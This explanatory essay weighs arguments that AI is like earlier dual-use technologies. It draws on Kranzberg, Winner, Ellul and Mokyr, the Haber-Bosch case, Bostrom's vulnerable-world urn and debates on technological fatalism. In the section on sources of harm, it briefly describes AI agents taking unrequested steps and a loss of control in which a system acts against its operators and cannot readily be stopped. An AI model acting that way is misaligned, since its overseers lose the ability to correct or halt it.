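# Dual use, technological fatalism and pessimism, and whether AI is unlike earlier technologies

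## What dual use, fatalism and pessimism mean

Dual use means that the same technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. People who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite dual use to argue that AI will turn out like other technologies, most of which have good and bad uses. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself, and gave the example of GPS, which she said began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes both remarks as examples of a view that people assert more often than they defend.

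People draw three conclusions from the argument. Some find it reassuring, because societies coped with earlier inventions and so will cope with AI. Others become technological fatalists, who believe that nobody's choices can change whether people develop a technology or what it does to society. They see the history of invention as a list of things that nobody managed to stop. Technological pessimists believe that a technology's harms will outweigh its benefits, or that nobody can separate the two, so anyone who accepts the good uses of AI must also accept the bad ones.

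If people draw such different conclusions from the same premises, each group must be adding something. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of what. It used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic conclusions about AI with pessimistic ones. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe), there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and human coders checked the extraction for only thirty speakers, but the finding fits the argument about hammers, whose premises everybody accepts.

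### Dual use and value-neutrality

Export law uses "dual use" more narrowly, for goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. GPS is dual-use in both senses, but pop music, which Fry says torturers have played on repeat, is dual-use only in the wider one. The legal distinction also doesn't separate beneficial uses from harmful ones, since an army can use a satellite to defend a country and a civilian can use a printer to forge banknotes.

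People easily move from dual use to a stronger claim, the value-neutrality thesis that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that people can judge only its uses. According to Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, while the public and many developers treat it as a platitude. Its fullest defence comes from Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining the artefacts, and we can't. His example is the blueprint of a road bridge, where he thinks the most anyone can point to is a number for the height.

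Miller answers that a value can have an effect without anyone noticing it. City benches with raised bars between the seats keep homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about the bars. Under his proposed test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The last condition is important because someone could say that the bars help frail people stand up, which would reopen the question of whether the bench embodies a value.

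Heyndels finds Miller's replies unconvincing but also rejects the thesis. Pitt looks for values in a purely physical description, but Heyndels thinks nobody can describe an artefact *as* an artefact without mentioning what it is for. Investigators can establish what a thing is for empirically, as biologists do with organs, and some functions are plainly moral or immoral. The gas chambers of the Holocaust are a standard example of an immoral function. Heyndels also points out that the strong form of the thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample refutes it.

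This seems right, but a critic of the thesis can agree that hammers are neutral, and someone who wants reassurance about AI can give up the general thesis and still maintain that AI is neutral. Refuting the thesis also doesn't refute dual use, because a technology can have both good and bad uses and still make one kind much easier than the other. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes this point about guns, which raise the chance that people will die in a particular way. It adds that autonomous weapons, unlike hammers, can kill without anyone operating them.

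### Kranzberg's law and Winner's artefacts

The best-known alternative to value-neutrality is the historian Melvin Kranzberg's statement that "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." It is the first of six laws that Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, offered as truisms from a long career. He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have very different results in different settings. His main example is the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it after learning that it threatened birds, fish and eventually people, and they could afford slightly more expensive substitutes. India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT cut Indian malaria cases from 100 million a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500.

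In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), Schatzberg and Vinsel each discuss one law. Schatzberg complains that Kranzberg's explanation adds little to the old idea of unintended consequences. He prefers a bolder reading, in which technology is a form of human action and so contains human values, good and evil, from the start. But Kranzberg's modest version may be more useful for forecasting, because a forecaster who follows it will ask where a technology will arrive and who will be able to afford the alternatives.

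Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued more specifically that some artefacts favour particular arrangements of power, sometimes because their design settles a dispute. His famous example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which he says the planner Robert Moses specified so that buses, and therefore poor and Black passengers, could not reach the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story. Winner's example of the tomato harvester doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and as far as he knew, nobody had planned its effects. The machine cost over $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s.

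He also describes technologies that leave less room for choice. Some *require* a certain political order. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which he thinks any state must keep under a rigid chain of command. Others are only *compatible* with one. Advocates of solar power, for example, argue that it suits local, democratic control, but not that it makes democracy necessary. People often blur this difference between requiring and favouring when they say what a technology "leads to".

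### Two questions, four positions

Winner separates two choices that a society makes about a technology: whether to adopt it and, if so, how to design it. A thorough fatalist thinks both choices are illusory. Kranzberg quotes the historian Lynn White's reply that a device "merely opens a door", which nobody has to enter, and then asks whether people who have gone through can turn back. Winner argues that people have the most choice when a technology first arrives, and less as money, equipment and habit build up around it. If he is right, some of what looks inevitable is the result of earlier decisions.

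Technological fatalism is the view that no one can change the course of technology, and pessimism is the view that the outcome will be bad. The two views are independent, and people have held both, only one, or neither.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People can change the course** | Yann LeCun, on AI | Denis Hayes, on nuclear power |
| **People cannot change the course** | Karl Marx, on industrial machinery | Jacques Ellul, on modern technology |

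On the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied, the AI researcher LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can manage them by proceeding gradually and building countermeasures. Hayes, an environmentalist whom Winner quotes, thought that building more nuclear plants would inevitably push a society towards authoritarianism. He was a fatalist about the effects of nuclear power but not about its adoption, since he wanted people to choose solar energy instead.

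Marx is the table's example of an optimistic fatalist. On Winner's reading of *Capital*, Marx held that conditions latent in industrial technology would eventually dissolve the capitalist division of labour and make revolution easier. Marx's other writings leave more to politics than this classification suggests. Kranzberg uses Ellul, a French sociologist, to represent the view that technology has escaped human control. Ellul also argued that technology's good and bad effects are inseparable.

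Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels looked at the same kind of factory and concluded that its machinery would impose strict authority on workers even after a revolution. The two close allies thus reached opposite conclusions about what the same technology made inevitable, which is some reason to ask both optimistic and pessimistic fatalists for more than confident assertions.

### General-purpose technologies

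Economists often compare AI with electricity or steam because they consider all three general-purpose technologies. The concept comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), published as a journal article in 1995. They give three criteria: many sectors of the economy use the technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it, which in turn make it worth improving again. Diffusion, or how quickly the technology spreads through firms and households after its invention, is a separate matter.

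None of the criteria measures danger. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) note that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, though few people would call them a general-purpose technology. So even if AI meets all three criteria, the comparison with electricity supports forecasts about productivity better than forecasts about safety.

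### How analogies work and how well they predict

All these comparisons are arguments by analogy. An earlier case had certain features and ended in a certain way, and the new case has the same features, so it will probably end the same way. The inference is only as good as the link between the features and the ending. An opponent can defeat it by finding a difference that bears on the outcome, or by showing that the earlier case hasn't ended yet. American regulators once approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, based on a comparison with a similar port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove anything, and in 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

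The common argument about AI has this kind of weakness. It relies on AI having both good and bad uses, but so does nearly every technology, including those that societies handled well and those they handled badly, so this feature can't explain the difference. A useful analogy has to rely on something more specific, as the podcast guests' arguments do. As Koçak and colleagues paraphrase them, LeCun reasons that countermeasures have followed every past breakthrough, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people can recover from failures of cybersecurity but would get no second chance with superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The two men disagree about whether failures are recoverable, which is what matters for the analogy.

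*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports an experiment on whether analogies help forecasters. Experts predicted how eight real conflicts had ended or would end, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water. The working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), describes the design. The experts read short descriptions of the conflicts, disguised where necessary, and chose from three to six possible outcomes. One group used its own judgement. The other listed similar cases, wrote down similarities and differences, scored each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched its ending to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-scoring case as the forecast.

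Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right in 32% of 106 forecasts, and experts using structured analogies were right in 46% of 97. Structured analogies gave more accurate forecasts in seven of the eight conflicts. Experts who thought of two or more cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. The highest figure, 60%, came from experts who had at least two cases and had lived through the closest one, but it rests on 23 forecasts. The researchers later gave 60% as the method's accuracy in Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, when the fair figure would have been 46%.

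The experiment had other limits. The researchers did not assign experts to the groups at random, and they counted people who could think of no analogy as unaided. Choosing from a list of possible endings for eight disputes is also very different from predicting the open-ended effects of a new technology over decades. The results are still discouraging for anyone who reasons about AI from a single episode in history. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when experts drew on cases from their own or a close relative's experience, but 37% when they knew the cases only at second hand, as nearly everyone knows the history of fertiliser or the atom bomb.

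### Three sources of harm

Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies also go wrong when people have different harms in mind. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a technology to do harm, as when a person cracks a skull with a hammer. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. Either equipment fails, as when a tanker runs aground, or ordinary use has effects nobody foresaw, as with DDT.

A system's own unintended conduct is harder to find in the historical record. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention, and it can take steps that neither its developer nor its user asked for. This calls for different precautions from other accidents, though it could be classed as an accident caused by a design fault. Keeping the system away from criminals doesn't prevent it, and neither does having a well-meaning user, so someone has to monitor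 the system while it works. A loss of control occurs when the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

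## Nitrogen fixation: fertiliser and weapons from one process

Nitrogen fixation is the conversion of nitrogen gas into compounds that living things can use. Plants need nitrogen to build proteins, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78% of the air. Nineteenth-century farmers relied on manure, on crops such as clover, whose roots house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and on guano and nitrate shipped from South America. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating countries would go hungry within decades unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air.

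By 1913, German chemists had a factory turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Within two years the ammonia was going into artillery shells as well as fertiliser, and today ammonia helps to feed about half of humanity. Both effects were so large that the case is a good test of pessimism and of the comfort some people take from dual use.

### How the Haber-Bosch process works

The chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated the reaction in his laboratory in 1909. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned it into an industrial process, and BASF opened the first plant at Oppau, on the Rhine, four years later. One molecule of nitrogen combines with three of hydrogen to make two of ammonia:

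N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways, and this was Haber's difficulty. A very strong triple bond holds the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule together, so the gas barely reacts when cold. Heat speeds up the reaction, but because making ammonia gives off heat, ammonia tends to break apart again at high temperatures.

Haber used pressure and a catalyst to get round this. Four molecules of gas become two, so squeezing the mixture favours ammonia. Nitrogen molecules split more easily on the catalyst's metal surface, so the reaction runs fast enough at a moderate temperature. Modern plants typically use iron at 400 to 500°C and 150 to 250 times atmospheric pressure. Only about 15% of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture, draws off the liquid ammonia and recycles the remaining gas. Most of the hydrogen comes from natural gas or coal,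 so the process emits a lot of carbon dioxide.

Factories turn the ammonia into urea, ammonium nitrate and other fertilisers. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (2008) that these fertilisers fed about 48% of the people then alive, or more than three billion. Such estimates depend on comparison with a world without the fertilisers, in which people might have eaten less meat or ploughed more land. Nobody can observe that world, but the estimates are still hard to dismiss. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives similar figures for 2000 in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, attributing to the fertilisers half the nutrients in the world's crops and 40% of the protein.

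Much of the nitrogen in the fertiliser is never eaten. Erisman and colleagues calculated that farming used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the process in 2005, while people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy and meat. Some of the rest washes into rivers as nitrate and feeds algae in coastal waters. Bacteria that decompose the dead algae use up the oxygen, leaving "dead zones" where fish cannot live. Soil microbes turn another part into nitrous oxide, which warms the climate and damages the ozone layer.

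### Explosives, and the separate matter of chlorine

Nitrogen compounds are also the basis of most conventional explosives. Factories make nitric acid by burning ammonia in air over a hot catalyst and dissolving the resulting nitrogen oxides in water. Manufacturers use the acid to make TNT from toluene and gun propellant from cotton. Nitric acid also reacts with more ammonia to form ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an explosive.

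When war began in 1914, Germany depended on Chilean nitrate for both fertiliser and explosives, and the British navy cut off the supply. That autumn BASF agreed to produce nitric acid from ammonia on an industrial scale. Its plant at Oppau was delivering the acid by the spring of 1915, and a much bigger ammonia plant at Leuna followed in 1917. Germany had other sources of fixed nitrogen, including a process based on calcium carbide, but historians generally doubt that it could have fought until 1918 without synthetic nitrogen.

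Accidental explosions have also killed people. In 1921 a store of fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate blew up at Oppau, killing more than 500. In 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut, killing more than 200.

Haber is also notorious for his work on poison gas, which did not depend on the ammonia process, although popular accounts often present both as results of the same discovery. The gas was chlorine, which contains no nitrogen and which German companies already made from salt for bleach and dyes. Haber proposed using it as a weapon, organised the special troops and supervised their attack near Ypres on 22 April 1915, when they released more than 150 tonnes from nearly 6,000 cylinders.

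This difference affects which harms a pessimist can say came with fertiliser. Explosives came from the same ammonia and often from the same plants, so a country that built an ammonia industry to feed itself also gained much of what it needed to make shells. But farmers would have had just as much fertiliser if Haber had refused to work on gas. The attack at Ypres is therefore evidence about Haber, the German army and the dual use of chlorine rather than nitrogen fixation.

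### Ellul's four propositions

The sociologist Jacques Ellul set out a more careful case for pessimism than a list of disasters. In *The Technological Bluff*, which appeared in English in 1990, he calls technical progress ambivalent, meaning that it always mixes good and bad effects. He rejects the familiar comparison with a knife, which can peel an apple or kill a neighbour, because he thinks a technique has effects of its own however people use it. This is a denial of the value-neutrality thesis, and he supports it with four propositions:

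- All technical progress has its price.
- At each stage it raises more and greater problems than it solves.
- Its harmful effects are inseparable from its beneficial effects.
- It has a great number of unforeseen effects.

Nitrogen fixation clearly supports Ellul's claim that technical advances have a price. He is less interested in money than in what an advance destroys. He complains that people rarely count the products that disappear, and Chilean nitrate is one of his examples. Before the First World War, taxes on nitrate exports supplied around half of the Chilean government's revenue, and synthetic nitrogen later ruined the industry. But Ellul admits that the price need not equal the gain, so an optimist can accept his claim without much difficulty.

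Ellul's claim that progress raises greater problems than it solves is the one that would justify pessimism, but nitrogen fixation is poor support for it. The process did replace one problem with several, if we count dead zones, nitrate in drinking water and nitrous oxide separately, but it is much harder to argue that together they are worse than the hunger of billions of people. Ellul could reply that keeping billions more people alive is part of the damage, since he lists overpopulation among the enormous problems that technique has created. Anyone who thinks those people's lives are worth having will reach the opposite conclusion. Ellul also says that gains and losses are too different in kind for anyone to compare them exactly, which makes his own claim that the problems are "greater" difficult to establish.

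Whether the harms are inseparable from the benefits depends on the harm. Military use was nearly inseparable, since anyone who can make ammonia can learn to make nitric acid. Ellul thinks people inevitably exploit such potential, and his simplest example is gunpowder. Chinese armies used gunpowder weapons for centuries, so he is wrong to say that the Chinese used gunpowder only for fireworks, but the error hardly hurts his argument.

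Pollution is easier to separate from the benefits of fertiliser. If most of the nitrogen never reaches anyone's food, farmers can in principle use less of it without growing much less, and some have done so. Under a series of national plans that began in the mid-1980s, Danish farmers roughly halved the nitrate leaching from their fields while maintaining their yields. Nobody has eliminated the remaining losses, but pollution should not count as inseparable from the benefits just because separating them is expensive.

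Ellul is more persuasive about dependence. He argues that people do not freely decide how to use a technique, because they have already adapted to it. For example, Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021 but abandoned the ban within seven months, amid protests by farmers. The next main rice harvest was still far smaller than usual. A society that could once have declined to adopt industrial nitrogen fixation may have no tolerable way to give it up a few generations later.

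Nitrogen fixation had effects that its inventors did not foresee. According to Mokyr, people did not suspect until much later that spreading nitrates on fields would lead to dead zones. The military use was no surprise, since chemists had been making explosives from nitrates for decades. Countercurrents' *Jacques Ellul a prophet for our tech saturated times* (2018) quotes Ellul's stronger claim, from 1954, that every technical application has unforeseeable side effects "more disastrous than the lack of the technique would have been." If Erisman and colleagues are even roughly right about who depends on fertiliser, nitrogen fixation is a counterexample to that claim.

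### Mokyr's reply and its limits

Mokyr accepts that inventions have nasty surprises. He calls an innovation's unexpected and unintended effects "bite-back", a term from the writer Edward Tenner. He explains that they are likely because inventors often get something to work before anyone understands why it works. Besides nitrogen, he mentions lead in petrol, asbestos in buildings and the spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer.

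He says that once people recognise the problem, regulators and companies usually look for a way to reduce the harm or replace the technique. The fix may cause new problems and need a further fix. Ellul describes nearly the same sequence but sees the problems accumulating. Mokyr sees people learning, and he thinks that fixing technology with more technology has worked more often than not. The Economist's *Pessimism v progress*, an editorial from the start of the 2020s, supports this with the example of car safety. American deaths per billion miles travelled fell from around 240 in the 1920s to around 12, partly because of airbags and other safety features.

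Mokyr acknowledges that this argument has limits. Fixes are not automatic, because the harm from pollution usually falls on a large population and the polluter has no reason to pay for a remedy until a regulator or a court requires it. Fixes are also harder when the damage is planetary. One country can ban asbestos from its own buildings, but a country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Some problems continually need new fixes, because insects become resistant to pesticides and criminals find ways around security software.

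Nitrogen illustrates the first two limits. Denmark could reduce leaching from its own fields, but nitrous oxide from any farm warms the whole planet. Emissions are still high more than a century after Oppau opened. Farmers who use slightly too much fertiliser protect their own harvests, while most of the damage falls on other people.

Every fix on Mokyr's list also took time, and in each case enough of society was still functioning to find the remedy and enforce it. His optimism is therefore much better supported for harms that build up slowly or strike locally than for a harm that arrives everywhere at once. Mokyr finds it hard to see how AI could be that kind of threat, but he also says that nobody understands AI's possible side effects well enough to estimate them, as scientists can for climate change. That ought to make him less confident in his judgment about the threat.

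### Two reassuring essays from 2026

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, wrote *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026) to oppose a proposed treaty banning superintelligence. Some of his arguments are about whether AI systems could have goals of their own, but his first is about dual use. He says the claim that AI will destroy humanity sounds much more plausible if "destroy" is replaced with "save". AI could help someone design a deadly virus, he says, but it could also help design vaccines against that virus and natural ones, so a ban would leave people without the means to protect themselves. He makes the same point about asteroids, runaway climate change and collapsing supply chains.

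Kaplan is right that people should count the disasters AI might prevent as well as those it might cause. He also wants regulation, so he isn't telling anyone to relax completely. But replacing one word with another only shows that both outcomes are possible. Ammonia went into fertiliser that fed people and explosives that killed them, and the harvests didn't protect anyone from the shells. Kaplan still needs to show that the protection AI offers would be large enough and would arrive in time.

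In his own example, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. No Western country authorised a fully tested Covid vaccine until December, by which time about 1.5 million people had died of the disease. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, which faster design would not have shortened. A virus spreads without a factory or a regulator's approval, so AI might be equally good at designing viruses and vaccines and still help attackers more.

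Kaplan also compares AI with cars, which kill over a million people a year but which most societies think are worth having. The comparison works for harms that a society can survive and learn to reduce, but it does not address the worry about extinction. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal* that the danger does not depend on a rogue system. He thinks the fundamental problem with artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies. He believes many people have wrongly dismissed the risk because they found a rogue system implausible.

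In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor tries to reassure readers in a different way, by reviewing a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. After the First World War, politicians and writers widely expected the next war to destroy it. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor says is about the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared nuclear fallout and then nuclear winter. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned of exhausted resources and runaway pollution.

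Landau-Taylor thinks these episodes follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sensible caveats. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest. He thinks the weak step is always from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that current fears about AI rely on the same step.

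This is a good reason to discount a prediction of doom that rests on little more than the confidence of the people making it. But people who predicted particular harms have often been right, so it would be a mistake to discount all pessimism equally. The Economist finds similar gloom in the 1970s, the 1920s and the nineteenth century, though it says critics of industrialisation worried "with good reason" about displaced artisans and the suffering of factory workers.

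Some predictions of disaster also failed because people acted on them. Crookes's wheat famine never came, largely because chemists did what he had asked. Ehrlich's famines did not come when he predicted, partly because farmers in Asia adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that responded well to heavy doses of synthetic nitrogen. Landau-Taylor himself writes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up during the 1970s, so the result doesn't show that worrying about pollution was unnecessary.

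He also concedes that technology's capacity to destroy grows over time, and that civilisation must be closer to a technological apocalypse than it was in 1918. He denies only that anyone can tell from past predictions whether it is five years away or five hundred. Many people find it more comforting than any argument that civilisation has survived thousands of inventions.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes that comfort in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Haber-Bosch would be pale grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky", not cautious. As an example of bad luck, he imagines a world where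 anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass.

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

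A short calculation shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose that people have drawn 100 balls, none of them black, and that every draw carries the same unknown risk *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Now find the largest risk that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

This is the 95% upper bound, and it means that 100 harmless draws cannot rule out, at the usual standard of statistics, a risk of about 3% per draw. At that risk, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 100 draws is 95%. Smaller risks fit the record better and give less alarming forecasts:

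| Risk per draw | Chance of 100 harmless draws | Chance of disaster in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 39% |
| 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 3% | 5% | 95% |

The 95% in the bottom row is the chance of disaster if the risk is as high as the record allows, and nobody has shown that it is. To get a single forecast, we have to say how likely each level of risk seemed before the first draw. If every level from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, the chance of disaster in the next 100 draws is about 50%. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to risks near 0% and near 100%, and the chance falls to about 29%. Someone who began by thinking black balls almost impossible would get a much lower figure. Because the result depends heavily on the starting assumption, the calculation doesn't establish that anything will go wrong, but it does show that we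 can't infer that nothing will from the fact that nothing has.

Another problem with the record is that any civilisation looking back will find that it has survived, because a black ball that killed everyone would leave nobody to count the draws. This matters most for extinction. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses, so the fact that no invention has caused one is real evidence, though limited by the number of draws.

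### Are inventions comparable draws?

Nobody knows how many draws there have been. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and a historian could as easily count 10,000 inventions. In that case the upper bound falls to 0.03% per draw, and the highest chance of disaster in the next 100 draws falls from 95% to about 3%. It returns to 95% only if we look 10,000 draws ahead. The result depends on how many draws are on record compared with how many we want to forecast, and a society that invents faster will make those future draws sooner.

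In the urn metaphor, a ball's colour is also fixed, whereas a technology's effects depend partly on the society that has it. Ammonia's effects changed after war broke out in August 1914, though the chemical was the same. Bostrom's formal hypothesis allows for this better, because it applies to what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including, for a few, the wish to destroy. If those conditions changed, a ball that would have been black might be grey.

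The draws are also not independent. Vaccines and sanitation make future diseases less dangerous, so drawing a white ball can make some of the balls still in the urn less dangerous. Kaplan's argument is most useful here, because a society that stopped inventing would also give up its future defences. Bostrom agrees that halting technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe. But if Landau-Taylor is right that destructive capacity grows over time, later draws are riskier than earlier ones, and a long harmless record makes the next draw look safer than it is.

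Inventors also usually have some idea of what they will find. Haber was looking for a way to make ammonia, and six years passed between his demonstration and the first nitric acid from Oppau. Governments and scientists can often see roughly what a line of research will produce, and may have time to prepare or to choose a different one. How much this helps depends on whether they can foresee the danger, as they could with the explosives but not with the dead zones.

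The most serious objection is that inventions may be too different to count together. The zip fastener proved harmless, but that isn't evidence about AI. An actuary can learn from thousands of house fires because the houses are alike in the ways that affect fire, and by the same standard most inventions would have to be left out of the count. This objection weakens the urn as a way of calculating risk, but it weakens the reassuring argument at least as much, since that argument also treats past inventions as evidence about the next one. If only five earlier technologies were similar enough to AI in power and reach to count, and all five proved survivable, the same calculation as before would rule out only risks above 45%.

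## Nuclear weapons and encryption: can the spread of a technology be stopped?

If some inventions are too dangerous for everyone to have, societies need a way to refuse them or to limit who gets them. Technological fatalists think no such way exists. Governments tried hard to control both nuclear weapons and encryption. Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, but strong encryption, which American law once classed as a munition, is in nearly every phone.

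### The fatalist argument

An invention becomes possible once the earlier inventions it depends on exist. By then many people can make it, so if one inventor holds back, someone else will make it. Whoever adopts it gains wealth or military power, and everyone who refused must copy them or fall behind. Refusing can affect who gets the technology first, and perhaps when, but fatalists conclude that it can't stop the technology from arriving.

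Ellul gave an early version of this argument in *The Technological Society*, which lists automatism, self-augmentation and autonomy among the characteristics of modern technique. By "technique" he means any method that people adopt for its efficiency, so the term covers bureaucracy and advertising as well as machines. He thinks that once one method is measurably more efficient than the rest, nobody really chooses it. EBSCO, a reference publisher, summarizes his view as being that people cannot ignore technique, let alone reverse it. Critics replied that nobody has ever seen "technique" decide anything, and that a close look at any invention shows people with their own interests arguing about what to build.

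The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who published an account of technological determinism in 2015, thinks these critics looked at history too closely. In 2025, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast by comparing history to the tides. Someone who noticed that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead would have found a real pattern, even without knowing how the Moon could move water. Scientists who knew only that wind and thrown stones move water would be wrong to dismiss it. Similarly, a historian who studies several centuries sees trends that nobody chose, even though a study of any one workshop would show people making choices.

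Dafoe attributes those trends to military and economic competition. A group can live as it likes until it needs resources that other groups also want, or until a stronger neighbour arrives. Lynn White remarked that a device merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who centralised gun-making and let military technology stagnate for about two centuries. He overstates the case when he says the Japanese lost the technology of firearms, since villagers kept guns to drive wild boar off their crops. But Japan had nothing to match the steamships that the American commodore Matthew Perry brought in 1853 to demand trade. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry. The sea had protected Japan while it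 let its military technology stagnate, but only until stronger countries decided to interfere.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bolder claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Much of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay concludes that full automation is inevitable and desirable.

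Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but much weaker evidence about what societies do with the invention afterwards. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the Aztecs knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but didn't use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push carts themselves. A fatalist could answer that the Aztecs' freedom to do without useful technologies ended when the Spanish arrived, much as Japan's ended when Perry did.

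Drago's other, more damaging complaint is that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable. They begin with nearly all technology but later limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". If a society refuses a technology, they can always say that its advantages weren't overwhelming enough. They use a version of this reply for human cloning, which they say would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge. But they do name a test in advance, saying that anyone who wants to know whether humanity can control technology should look at nuclear weapons.

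### Momentum and steering

The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position, which he called technological momentum. Like Winner, he thought that people have the most choice while a technology is young, but he also thought that a mature system shapes the people who run it. One of his cases was BASF, whose engineers had learned to run reactions at very high pressure to make ammonia. They looked for other uses for that skill and went on to make methanol, then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imports, and in 1933 BASF's parent company, IG Farben, signed a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for it. The deal followed from a long series of investments, but people could have made different ones.

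Momentum makes early decisions important, but that doesn't mean there were many good alternatives. Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate how many there were. He doubts, for instance, that more early investment would have made electric cars succeed much sooner, because the costs and benefits of each technology mattered more than which had a head start.

Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrict nuclear power, because coal, gas and other sources can replace it. Drago replies that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments still paid to develop wind and solar power before either could compete. Whether a dangerous technology has a substitute can therefore be partly a matter of choice. Dafoe agrees that this kind of steering is important but thinks it is difficult, because someone has to identify two workable paths and predict where each will lead before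 one dominates the market.

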